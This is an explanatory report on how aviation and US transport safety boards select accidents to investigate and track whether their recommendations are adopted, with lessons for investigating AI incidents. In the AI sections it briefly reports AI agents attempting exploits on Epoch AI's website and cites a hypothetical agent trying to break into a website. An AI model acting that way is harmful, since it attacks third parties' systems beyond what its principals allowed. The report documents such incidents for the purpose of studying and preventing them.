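# Choosing which AI incidents to investigate and tracking whether the lessons are acted on

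## What a safety investigation is, and why choice and follow-up matter

A safety investigation examines an accident or near-accident solely to prevent future ones. In transport, this is usually done by a safety board, a public body that establishes what happened, publishes a report and sends safety recommendations to whoever can remove the danger. The board does not punish anyone or settle claims. Aviation has had common rules for these investigations since 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) is now in its thirteenth edition. People who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) often use aviation as a model.

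AI has no comparable system. Databases list hundreds of AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm) a year, but official investigators have looked closely at very few. A body that investigated more of them would have to choose its cases and then find out whether anyone had acted on its advice. Transport boards have decades of experience with both.

### From the first call to the closed file

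In July 2013 a fire broke out in a parked, empty Boeing 787 at London Heathrow. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's aviation safety board, investigated the fire. Its *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025) describes the main steps of the investigation.

According to the AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024*, every case begins with a notification, usually by telephone or electronic message, and staff respond at any hour. The AAIB then assesses whether the event calls for an investigation. The Heathrow fire was neither an accident nor a serious incident under ICAO's definitions, which for aircraft with a crew cover only the time between boarding for a flight and leaving the aircraft. No trigger, or written condition, therefore required the AAIB to investigate. The Chief Inspector used legal powers to open an investigation anyway and sent a team at once. Choosing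 a case without a trigger is called discretionary selection.

The evidence was mostly physical. Heat had damaged the top of the rear fuselage around the emergency locator transmitter, a radio beacon that helps rescuers find a crashed aircraft. The inspectors found nothing else in that area that stored enough energy to start a fire, and a forensic examination of the beacon also suggested that it was the source. Crossed battery wires under the beacon's compartment cover had probably created a path for a short circuit. Tests by the makers of the aircraft and the beacon confirmed this as the most likely cause, most probably combined with the early depletion of a single battery cell.

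The AAIB issued fourteen safety recommendations while the investigation was still running. ICAO requires a board to recommend any preventive action it thinks urgent, at any stage of an investigation. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible, and a board that misses that date must publish a progress statement on each anniversary. Before publication, the other states involved normally have thirty days to comment on the draft. The board must include the substance of their comments in the text or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comments, but these states cannot veto the report.

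A state that receives a recommendation then has ninety days to reply, saying what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing. After the Heathrow fire, the beacon's manufacturer began to redesign it, and Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, also took safety actions. The last step is closure, when a board decides it has nothing more to ask of the recipient. Annex 13 has no standard for closure, so boards set their own.

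### Why boards stand apart from courts and regulators

Under ICAO's Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. Even ICAO's definition of "causes" adds that identifying a cause does not imply fault.

A case from Belfast shows why this rule is useful. In July 2017 a Boeing 737-800 took off with its engines at 60% of their maximum rated thrust, left the ground at the very end of the runway and hit a 36-centimetre-tall light 29 metres beyond it. The outside air temperature in the flight management computer was −52°C, when the true figure was 16°C. An inquiry into blame could have stopped at whoever typed the number, but the AAIB also examined the equipment. It found that the computer could not alert the crew to the wrong temperature, and that the device the pilots used to calculate take-off performance did not display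 the engine speed they needed for an independent check. A manufacturer can add an alert, which could warn the next crew that mistypes a temperature.

Separation from the courts also helps witnesses speak openly, since those who expect their statements to be used in a prosecution have reason to keep quiet. ICAO gives this as its reason for restricting the release of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical details and draft reports. A designated authority may still release a record if it judges that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Before releasing one for legal proceedings, it must be satisfied that a material fact cannot be determined without it. The factors it weighs include signs of gross negligence or criminal intent.

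Police and courts run their own inquiries with their own experts. When safety investigators and a court need the same flight recorder, a court official can carry it to the laboratory so that it stays in legal custody. Because the inquiries are separate, a bereaved family that wants someone held responsible must look outside the safety investigation, and may be unable to get some of the best evidence.

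Investigators should be independent of regulators because a regulator approves designs and licenses operators, and those decisions may have contributed to the accident. ICAO's template for a final report has a heading for organisations that influenced the operation, and gives the regulatory authority as an example. Annex 13 therefore requires each state to set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere.

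### Accidents, incidents and near misses

ICAO defines an accident as an occurrence involving a death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, and its difference from an accident "lies only in the result". The Belfast take-off was a serious incident because the aircraft continued to Corfu undamaged, but avoided a further collision only because the ground beyond the runway was flat and clear of obstacles.

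The wider term is near miss: an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. By the AAIB's account, ICAO brought serious incidents into Annex 13 in 1992. States must now investigate them when the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms, and ICAO recommends that they do so for lighter ones. The AAIB has counted its field investigations, the cases that typically involve sending out a team, over the twenty years from mid-2003 to mid-2023:

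| Type of flying | Accidents investigated | Of these, led to recommendations | Incidents and serious incidents investigated | Of these, led to recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and emergency services | 126 | 65 | 279 | 116 |
| General aviation and sport | 512 | 174 | 51 | 19 |

The AAIB takes these figures as proof that investigating events without serious harm is worthwhile. The figures support that claim, since a board that investigated only accidents would have missed 116 of the 181 commercial investigations that led to a recommendation. However, investigations of commercial accidents led to recommendations more often than investigations of other commercial events (52% against 42%).

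Investigators can learn a lot from a near miss because the aircraft is intact, its data are easy to retrieve, and the crew can explain what they saw and did. Political pressure is also lower, and investigators can find out which safeguard held, something they can seldom learn from wreckage. However, early information is often too limited to judge how close the aircraft came to an accident.

### What counts as an AI incident

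The idea for the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, came from aviation. Its page *Defining an "AI Incident"* illustrates the aviation terms with a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. For AI, the editors use "incident" for both. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on every factual claim.

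The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of four kinds. These are injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment (definition reproduced in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident is an "AI hazard".

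So if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, tries to break into a website but does no harm, the database's editors can list the event as an incident, while the OECD's terms would class it as a hazard. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find the same split across the field, and find that legal reporting thresholds are narrower still. They know of no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They also point out that a single model can fail in the same way for thousands of users, and nobody has settled whether that counts as one incident or thousands. Aviation rarely has this problem, because a crash happens once, in one place.

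### More reports than investigators

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The pace has since risen. The newest entry was number 1361 at the end of January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for that winter, and number 1828 by mid-November, 467 more in nine and a half months. These dates are when incidents were added to the database, and some of the events happened years earlier. In an August 2026 roundup, Atherton warns against reading clusters as trends, because a run of cases from Kosovo appeared only after Atherton had gone looking for them.

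The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from news articles, produces far larger numbers. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a peak of 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and a recent average above 300 a month. By early December the monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Neither collection measures how often AI does harm, because the first depends on what its editors pursue and the OECD's depends on what journalists cover. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

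AI incidents receive very little investigation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Only 48, or one in twenty, had a tagged response from a developer, deployer or other party, and a response can be as slight as a public acknowledgement. Most of the incidents had no official investigation report. Richards and colleagues single out one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Because it was a transport accident, official bodies investigated it and published their reports. The researcher Carl Macrae was later able to identify twenty-four sources of risk from the published accounts.

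The AAIB completes about 48 field investigations a year. A board with that capacity that worked only on AI could investigate roughly one in twelve of the incidents now entering the AI Incident Database, or one in seventy-five of those in the OECD's monitor. Many would not deserve the effort. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's August roundup, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, where the cause of the harm is usually clear. Another 18 involved robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 involved AI agents and cybersecurity. Somebody still has to sort the incidents, and even that strains human labour. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify the reports.

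The choice matters all the more because a case that nobody investigates is hard to learn from later. Ezell and colleagues point out that AI incident databases do not systematically record what an analyst needs to find causes, such as an agent's activity logs or its written reasoning. Even victims can lack this information. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents run by a testing firm had attempted exploits on its website. It named no model or developer because it had not independently verified which were involved. A board that investigated only after deaths would pass over such a case, and the logs might be gone by the time a similar agent did damage.

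### A recommendation is only a request

Choosing the right incidents to investigate achieves nothing if nobody acts on the advice. ICAO defines a safety recommendation as a proposal, and the recipient may decline it. When recipients do act, the results can reach well beyond the original case. The AAIB investigated an Airbus A340-600 that lost power in one engine in mid-flight, and then began to lose it in another, because fuel was not moving between its tanks and the pilots got no warning. Six recommendations from that investigation, which the AAIB dates to 2007, led to redesigned fuel systems on the A340 and the larger A380, and to a requirement for independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft. The European regulator proposed that requirement in 2011, so anyone checking after a year or two would have found the work unfinished.

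Annex 13, the international rules for investigating aviation accidents, was almost sixty years old when ICAO added a time frame for replies to recommendations in 2010. Monitoring of progress became mandatory only in 2018. The state that issues a recommendation only has to record the replies, though some national boards also calculate an acceptance rate, the share of closed recommendations that recipients answered acceptably. The state that receives the recommendation monitors its own progress, and no standard in the Annex requires anyone else to check that the promised change was made or that it works.

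## How the US transport safety board chooses accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents in the United States. By law, it has almost no choice about which aircraft accidents to investigate, but it can choose road crashes almost freely. Its records therefore show how both arrangements work under the same board and budget.

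### What the law requires

Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lists the board's duties for each form of transport. The board must investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, from an airliner to a home-built plane. Classifying an event as an accident triggers an investigation, so an owner or operator can appeal the NTSB staff's classification unless somebody died.

The board chooses which road crashes to investigate. Until May 2024, it had to choose them in cooperation with a state. It now works alongside any state investigation, and the board and the state must coordinate so that each gets the information it needs in time.

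The NTSB must investigate pipeline accidents that cause a death, substantial property damage or significant harm to the environment. It must also investigate any ship accident that counts as a "major marine casualty", a term that it and the Coast Guard define in joint regulations. Finally, it must investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem, or whose investigation would serve its legal purposes. Because the board makes these judgements itself, this last duty in effect lets it investigate nearly any transport accident.

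Until 2024, the board had to investigate every railroad accident that involved a death, substantial property damage or a passenger train. Congress then exempted accidents at grade crossings, where a road crosses the tracks, and accidents involving trespassers. The board can still choose to investigate these, and must do so if a passenger or crew member on a passenger train dies or is seriously hurt. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that trespassing is the leading cause of rail-related deaths, but that the board investigates such deaths "extremely rarely" because its resources are limited and the safety benefits are small. The amendment brought the law closer to what the board was already doing.

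A 2018 law required the NTSB to set up, within a year, an accident database covering all modes of transport. One of its purposes is to help the board select accidents and allocate "limited resources". The database must hold a historical record of the accidents the board investigates, but the law does not require a record of the others, which makes it hard to check whether the board chose well. Another provision partly fills this gap by making the board give Congress an annual list of the accidents it was required to investigate but did not, with its reasons.

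### Cases, staff and money

According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board's regular funding is $145 million a year. It had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal 2024. Each year it handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones. In 2025 it sent investigators to 242 domestic cases. The table counts staff as full-time equivalents and excludes laboratory and management staff.

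| Mode | What the board must investigate | Staff, fiscal 2025 | Spending, fiscal 2025 | Launches, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Every civil aircraft accident | 118 | $39.7 million | 166 |
| Highway | Only the crashes it selects | 33 | $11.0 million | 16 |
| Marine | Major casualties | 22 | $6.9 million | 60, together with rail and pipelines |
| Railroad, pipeline and hazardous materials | Deaths, substantial damage and most passenger-train accidents, with the exceptions above | 45 | $15.2 million | See marine |

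WorkBoat, a trade magazine, puts the usual number of marine investigations at 30 to 40 a year.

The board investigates few highway crashes compared with the number of people who die on the roads. *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 77 highway investigations launched from 2014 to 2018, or about 15 a year. Transport accidents killed about 39,000 people in 2018, most of them on the roads. That is more than 2,000 road deaths for each crash the board investigated.

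The board does not have the resources to investigate every railroad accident that the law requires it to. In 2025 it investigated 24 and did not investigate another 521 that met the legal requirements. It gave limited resources as the reason for 513 of these. It saw little safety benefit in investigating two others, because its investigators thought they were unlikely to issue or repeat a recommendation. Nobody had notified it of the remaining six.

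Most of the 521 accidents were minor. Section 1131 gives no figure for "substantial" damage, and for this list the board counts any accident above the reporting limit in federal rail data. That threshold brings in 387 freight accidents in which nobody died. But the list also includes six fatal accidents outside urban transit. The board had not heard about five of them, including three in which on-track equipment struck someone. A trigger for investigation works only if someone reports the event. The board also did not investigate 21 pipeline accidents, three of them fatal, because it lacked the resources.

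### From a full team to a desk

The law requires the board to investigate certain accidents but lets it decide how thoroughly. If nobody has alleged that the government was at fault, the board can ask the Department of Transportation to collect the facts, and then use the department's report to determine the probable cause.

In the most thorough investigations, an investigator-in-charge leads a full team of specialists in subjects such as engines, weather and human performance, each of whom heads a working group. The groups include "parties", such as the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union, which supply technical knowledge. Parties are not allowed to send lawyers, but they can still face lawsuits over the same accident. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board*, an audit from November 2006, acknowledged this conflict of interest but found that the system appeared to work well.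 A full highway team has an investigator-in-charge and five specialists, with support from experts in crash reconstruction.

The board can carry out a full investigation even when no one has died. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, and also criticised the regulator's inspections. The final report, published more than seventeen months after the accident, made 19 new recommendations.

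Most accidents get a much smaller investigation. A single regional investigator often handles a crash on a private or training flight, calling on specialists where necessary. In what GAO called "desk investigations", NTSB staff do not visit the scene but get their information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by post, email or telephone. By 2008 the board had a written policy on which aviation accidents to investigate at the scene and which to handle remotely. According to GAO, the choice depended on whether anyone had died and on the type of aircraft.

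In 2025 the board's members adopted 18 investigation reports themselves. Staff issued the other 1,418 under delegated authority, and 1,350 of those were about aviation. The board cannot decline to investigate an aircraft accident, so in aviation it selects by deciding how much work each one deserves.

### What the auditors found

The 2006 audit found that some of the board's offices had detailed written criteria for choosing accidents and others had none. The highway office had to pick from about six million crashes a year, and sorted candidates into four tiers:

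- **Tier 1:** five or more deaths, mostly in passenger vehicles.
- **Tier 2:** two or more deaths, or one or more of various other circumstances.
- **Tier 3:** one death together with at least one such circumstance.
- **Tier 4:** any other accident that might raise significant safety issues.

For railways, pipelines and hazardous materials, the board's internal orders only repeated the law. Officials in the office covering these accidents told GAO they found it difficult to decide which ones to investigate. The office's number of investigators and technical specialists had fallen from 37 in fiscal 2000 to 31 at the start of fiscal 2007. In 2005 the board investigated 9 of 3,191 railroad accidents, while the rail regulator, which had far more field staff, investigated 98.

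GAO concluded that without a policy the board could not be sure, or show others, that it was using its resources where they would do most for safety. Someone from the rail industry had asked why the board ignored four accidents in 2006. At least three were collisions, a problem covered by the board's own list of most wanted safety improvements. Board officials said they gave new safety issues priority over ones they had already identified. GAO thought this reasonable, but pointed out that the board had not written the rule down or told the industry about it.

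A board that follows this rule and skips problems it already knows about will collect less evidence that its earlier advice still matters. The board's later highway policy, by contrast, gave priority to crashes involving conditions on a "Watch List", which included conditions that could support earlier recommendations.

By April 2008 the board had written criteria for choosing rail, pipeline and hazardous materials accidents, which gave weight to collisions, derailments, deaths and injuries, among other factors. It later added criteria for highway and marine accidents. In *National Transportation Safety Board*, GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Dillingham (2009) said the board had by then fully implemented GAO's recommendation on choosing accidents.

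That verdict rested on the board's policies and procedures, and Dillingham did not report whether its choices had improved. Written criteria can make a refusal easier to explain, but they did not give the board more investigators, and it still has to refuse most cases. Its rail, pipeline and hazardous materials office launched only 57 investigations from 2014 to 2018, or about 11 a year.

### A duty to investigate everything

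In fiscal 2025 the aviation office issued 1,188 investigation reports, and six led to safety recommendations. The highway office issued eight reports, and four did. Dividing each office's spending by its number of reports gives about $33,000 per aviation report and $1.4 million per highway report. These figures are rough because they leave out laboratory work and include the cost of helping with foreign investigations, but the highway figure is about 40 times the aviation one.

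From 2014 to 2018, according to GAO, the aviation office launched 992 investigations and issued 283 recommendations, or about three recommendations for every ten investigations. The highway office issued about 26 recommendations for every ten investigations, and the rail, pipeline and hazardous materials office issued about 43. Part of the gap arises because an office that can choose its cases will favour those likely to produce recommendations. The number of recommendations is also a poor measure of how many lives they might save.

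The duty has put investigators under strain. In 2004 the aviation office, citing a severe shortage of regional investigators, told staff to be more selective about visiting accident scenes so that they spent less effort where there was little safety "payback". GAO warned that the number of staff working on aviation might limit the board's work on other transport, especially railways, where accidents may have wider implications. Investigations that led to recommendations took an average of 638 days in 2006, up from 410 in 1996, probably in part because investigators sometimes had to start on new accidents before finishing old ones. Since 2024, if a report is unfinished two years after the accident, the board has had to explain why to Congress and then give an update every 90 days.

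However, much of what small investigations achieve does not appear in counts of recommendations. The NTSB also records "safety actions", changes that follow from its work without a formal recommendation. Of the 356 it recorded in 2025, 320 were in aviation and five were in highways. In one case, a training aircraft in Gainesville, Texas, lost all engine power after its fuel pump failed. An inspector asked the flight school to check its four other aircraft for fuel system contamination, and three had it.

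Small cases can also reveal a pattern when taken together. In 2025 the board warned pilots of Van's Aircraft, a make of light aeroplane, after several had flown above the maximum safe speed and their aircraft had broken up in the air. It also issued recommendations about cracks in the landing gear of some Cessna 210s, drawing on investigations it had already closed. A board that investigated only the most striking accidents could easily have missed both problems.

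### The pull of publicity

Because the highway office can choose which crashes to investigate, it can put a full team on a few of them, but public attention can also influence the choice. One of the office's published reasons for investigating a crash is that it generates "high interest" because of its circumstances or because it involves an emerging technology. Aviation guidance in force in 2006 was more explicit, calling for investigation of accidents likely to attract significant public interest or involving "individuals of national prominence".

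People in the rail industry told GAO that the board mostly investigated large or controversial accidents. They believed that investigating the causes of some small accidents could have helped prevent larger ones. GAO reported this as an opinion and did not test it. It is plausible, because the same fault may derail either an empty wagon or a full passenger train.

Recent highway cases suggest that attention is only part of the explanation. Of the four highway reports dated June to September 2025, three involved a school bus or a coach, although most road deaths involve neither. But one of those three concerned a single death, in Wisconsin, where a 17-year-old driver who was texting swerved past a stopping school bus and hit and killed a 13-year-old waiting to board. The board used the case to examine phone use by drivers and the lack of technology to avoid such collisions, which are problems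 on every road.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the board resists pressure from publicity to investigate an accident, because the annual list of uninvestigated accidents covers only those it had a duty to investigate. For highways, the 2025 list reads "None to Report". Congress can count the derailments that the board did not investigate, but it gets no list of the road crashes that the board considered and turned down.

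## How often the US board's recommendations are adopted

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations* web page, updated in August 2026. The board told Congress that recipients had carried out 82% of the recommendations it had closed. That figure excludes open recommendations, many of which stay open for years.

### From issue to closure

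In 2021 the board sent A-21-47, its 47th aviation recommendation that year, to the FAA. The board wanted the FAA to require a safety assessment of the antiskid system, which stops the wheels from locking under braking, in every new design of large aircraft. The assessment would cover the risk of someone crossing the system's wires. Like every new recommendation, A-21-47 started with the status "Open—Await Response".

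The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to send a formal written reply to a board recommendation. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and include a timetable for any planned action and reasons for any refusal. The law sets no deadline for completing the action. The board publishes the reply in a free online database.

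An order from the Department of Transportation (2026), which replaced one from 1994, sets a 30-day limit for replies to urgent recommendations. It also requires the FAA and its sister agencies to meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and to alert the department's policy office when a dispute over cost or practicality reaches an impasse. The statute's 90-day duty to reply does not cover manufacturers, states or unions, but the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to reply within the same limits and to send an update at least once a year.

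NTSB staff evaluate each reply, and the board's members approve a grade. In the antiskid case, the FAA proposed a wider rule on safety assessments, and in March 2023 the board warned that the proposal would not satisfy its recommendation. The FAA replied that it would address the board's comments in the final rule and could not discuss them sooner. It published the rule in August 2024 without resolving the board's concerns, and reported no further plans. In 2025 the board closed the recommendation and graded the FAA's response unacceptable.

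### What the grades mean

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* defines the grades. The last column of this table shows how each grade affects the acceptance rate under the groupings in the board's annual report.

| Status | Meaning | Effect on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Await Response, or Response Received | The recipient has not replied, or the board has not yet graded the reply | None |
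| Open—Acceptable Response, or Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked, or something else that would meet the same aim | None |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board is still pressing for action | None |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked | Raises it |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the aim in a different way | Raises it |
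| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the board had envisioned | Raises it |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient refused and further argument seems pointless, or it missed the board's time goals | Lowers it |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Lowers it |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board to drop the request, had already complied, or was the wrong organisation to ask | None |
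| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the request, for example because the company went out of business | None |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer and more suitable recommendation covers the same problem | None |

When the board replaces a recommendation with a newer one, it can record whether the recipient's response to the old one was acceptable. The annual report's definitions of acceptable and unacceptable closures leave out these replaced recommendations, whichever way the board judged the response. A refusal can therefore drop out of the acceptance rate if the board reissues the recommendation in different words.

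One recommendation can have many recipients. The NTSB grades each recipient separately, but the recommendation's overall status is the most common grade among those whose cases are still open. In the NTSB's example, two of seven recipients have finished. Of the other five, two have acceptable plans, one has an unacceptable response, one has not replied and one is waiting for a grade. The overall status is "Open—Acceptable Response", although only two of the five had that grade. Only the individual grades show which recipients refused.

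### The acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the number of recommendations closed as acceptable divided by the number closed as either acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) lists a rate for each year from 1988, when it was 80.5%, to 2008, when it was 82.2%. The rate never rose above 82.5% in that period. These figures are probably running totals since 1967, because single-year rates would vary much more.

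The 82% rate in the latest annual report covers more than 13,000 closed recommendations. Even if recipients had refused all 125 that the board closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The long-run rate therefore barely reflects recent changes in recipients' willingness to act.

Figures for a single year are more sensitive. The NTSB's web page counts 67 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 9 as unacceptable:

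67 ÷ (67 + 9) = 88%

The annual report gives 113 and 12 for the same year, a rate of 90%. Both publications describe the same counting method, but neither explains why their figures differ.

The 88% is a share of the recommendations the board closed in 2025, many of which dated from earlier years, so it does not show how much of what the board asked for in 2025 was carried out. The board issued 131 recommendations that year, but that figure counts each recommendation once, while the closures count each recipient separately. Counting each recipient separately, the board issued 302 recommendations in 2025, more than twice as many as it closed with either grade.

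The annual report's figures for individual agencies show how much the rate can hide. The rates in this table are calculated from its counts.

| Recipient | Closed acceptable, 2025 | Closed unacceptable, 2025 | Acceptance rate | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
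| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 100% | 26 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not given |

The highway safety agency's adoption rate for the year is 100%, even though the board considers its response to 62 open recommendations unacceptable. Those recommendations will lower the rate only if the board gives up on them and closes them. The FAA's rate is 60% partly because the board gave up on some of the recommendations it had made to the FAA. Three of the FAA's six unacceptable closures were of 2019 recommendations about air tours and flights classed as "aerial work". The board wrote that it still believed in them but closed them because the FAA would do no more.

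### Following one group over time

A cohort rate measures the share of all recommendations issued in one period that recipients carried out within a fixed number of years. Open recommendations stay in the calculation, so the rate cannot be raised by recipients delaying or by a board keeping unadopted recommendations open.

The NTSB's regular statistics do not include a cohort rate, but a study in the journal *Safety* has most of what is needed to estimate one. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment*, examined all 187 aviation recommendations issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025 the board had closed 80 as acceptable, 29 as unacceptable and 9 for other reasons. The remaining 69 were still open. These counts produce two very different results:

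- **Acceptance rate:** 80 ÷ (80 + 29) = 73%
- **Share of the whole group carried out so far:** 80 ÷ 187 = 43%

The 43% is an upper limit on the five-year cohort rate, if closure is taken as the sign that the work is done, because every recommendation had had at least five years and the oldest had had ten. The final share will probably be higher, since recipients had acceptable plans for 55 of the open recommendations. If they complete all 55, the share will reach 72%.

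Closure is an imperfect sign of adoption because the board can close a recommendation long after the recipient has acted on it. In 2018 the board urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release. The FAA did so within three days, but the board took 129 days to close the recommendation.

Most recommendations take years to close. Among the 118 that the board had closed, the median time from issue to closure was 1,463 days, or about four years, and the slowest took almost eight. The median understates the usual wait because it excludes recommendations that are still open. When those are included, more than half (108 of 187) either took more than 1,766 days, or nearly five years, to close or had already been open for longer than that.

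In 2016, the board made two recommendations to the FAA about operators of charter flights and air taxis. One asked the FAA to require these operators to adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling risks. The board repeated this request seven times before a new FAA rule allowed it to close the recommendation in August 2024. The other asked the FAA to require the operators to install flight data recorders. In January 2025, that recommendation was still open, and the board rated the FAA's response unacceptable.

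Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reporting for InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, a journalism centre at Indiana University, counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the board to repeat its concerns about recorders. *Up in the Air*, their report, includes the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. The count shows that the problem kept coming up in investigations, but it does not establish that recorders would have prevented any of the deaths.

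### Which recommendations recipients accept

Roggow also sorted the 187 recommendations by theme, allowing each to have several. Acceptance rates calculated from those counts differ considerably:

| Theme | Closed acceptable | Closed unacceptable | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people interact with equipment | 21 | 4 | 84% |
| Procedures | 25 | 8 | 76% |
| Management, staffing or regulation | 37 | 18 | 67% |
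| Training | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| All recommendations | 80 | 29 | 73% |

Recommendations about equipment were adopted most often, and those about training, management or regulation were adopted less often than average. Eleven of the 14 open recommendations with unacceptable responses involved management, staffing or regulation. A plausible reason is that a manufacturer can often redesign a part by itself, while a new regulation has to go through a long public process.

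However, the numbers are small, and Roggow did all the coding alone and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Recommendations on different themes also tended to go to different recipients. The FAA received 131 of the 187 recommendations, mostly about management or regulation, while manufacturers received mainly requests about equipment. The equipment recommendations may have been adopted more often because of who received them.

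The board once sent the same request to the FAA and to three companies that run control towers under contract. It asked them to use recent mid-air collisions in training their controllers and to brief staff on the controllers' errors. All three companies satisfied the board, but the FAA did not. This is only one case, but the content of the request cannot explain the difference.

Featherston and colleagues, who looked at a longer period, counted 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA. The board had closed nearly 25% of those sent to the FAA as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. Another 187 were still open (the match with Roggow's total is a coincidence), about a third of them with unacceptable responses. Fifteen had been open for more than a decade. The remaining roughly 62% were recommendations that the FAA had adopted or that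 the board had closed for some other reason.

The 25% includes replaced recommendations, some of which the board may have found a better way to express, so it is not a refusal rate. It is also a share of all recommendations, including open ones, so it cannot be compared directly with the 18% of closed recommendations that recipients did not carry out. The two figures therefore do not show that the FAA was only slightly more resistant than other recipients.

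The board can also grade a response unacceptable when the recipient has made considerable progress. After a regional jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people, the board sent the FAA 11 recommendations. The FAA carried out most of them. The board closed two as unacceptable because the FAA had applied the changes to airlines but not to other kinds of flights for hire.

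Cost is a common point of dispute. Randy Babbitt, who led the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told the reporters that the agency's rules must pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the NTSB faces no such constraint. In the correspondence on recommendations with unacceptable FAA responses, the reporters found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases and the word "cost" in 90. A word search can't establish that cost decided these cases. But Babbitt's account does suggest why some refusals last so long, since the board can judge a change necessary for safety even when the FAA cannot show that its benefits justify its cost.

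### The Most Wanted List

From 1990 to 2023 the board used its Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements to draw attention to the main improvements that had yet to be made. Roggow, citing a former NTSB official, writes that an issue had to offer large safety gains nationally, have or need high public visibility, and be achievable in a reasonable time. Even so, several issues stayed on the list for years.

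The law, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2024, also required the Secretary of Transportation to report to Congress every February on each recommendation on the list that was sent to the department. The reports had to continue until the department took final regulatory action or stated that it would take none. If a report was a month late, the board had to notify the responsible committees in both houses.

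When the NTSB (2023) announced the end of the list, it said the list had been useful "especially in the days before social media", but that the board could now promote its recommendations and respond to new problems more flexibly without one. A few months later, Congress repealed the reporting duty tied to the list.

No single programme replaced the list. The NTSB's *Advocacy* describes continuing work with industry and campaign groups, and in 2025 staff held 62 meetings with recipients and others about recommendations. Each month the board's website features a few recommendations that recipients have carried out. As Roggow points out, this reverses the emphasis of the list, which publicised unresolved problems. Recipients now have less reason to fear appearing on the board's website if they do nothing.

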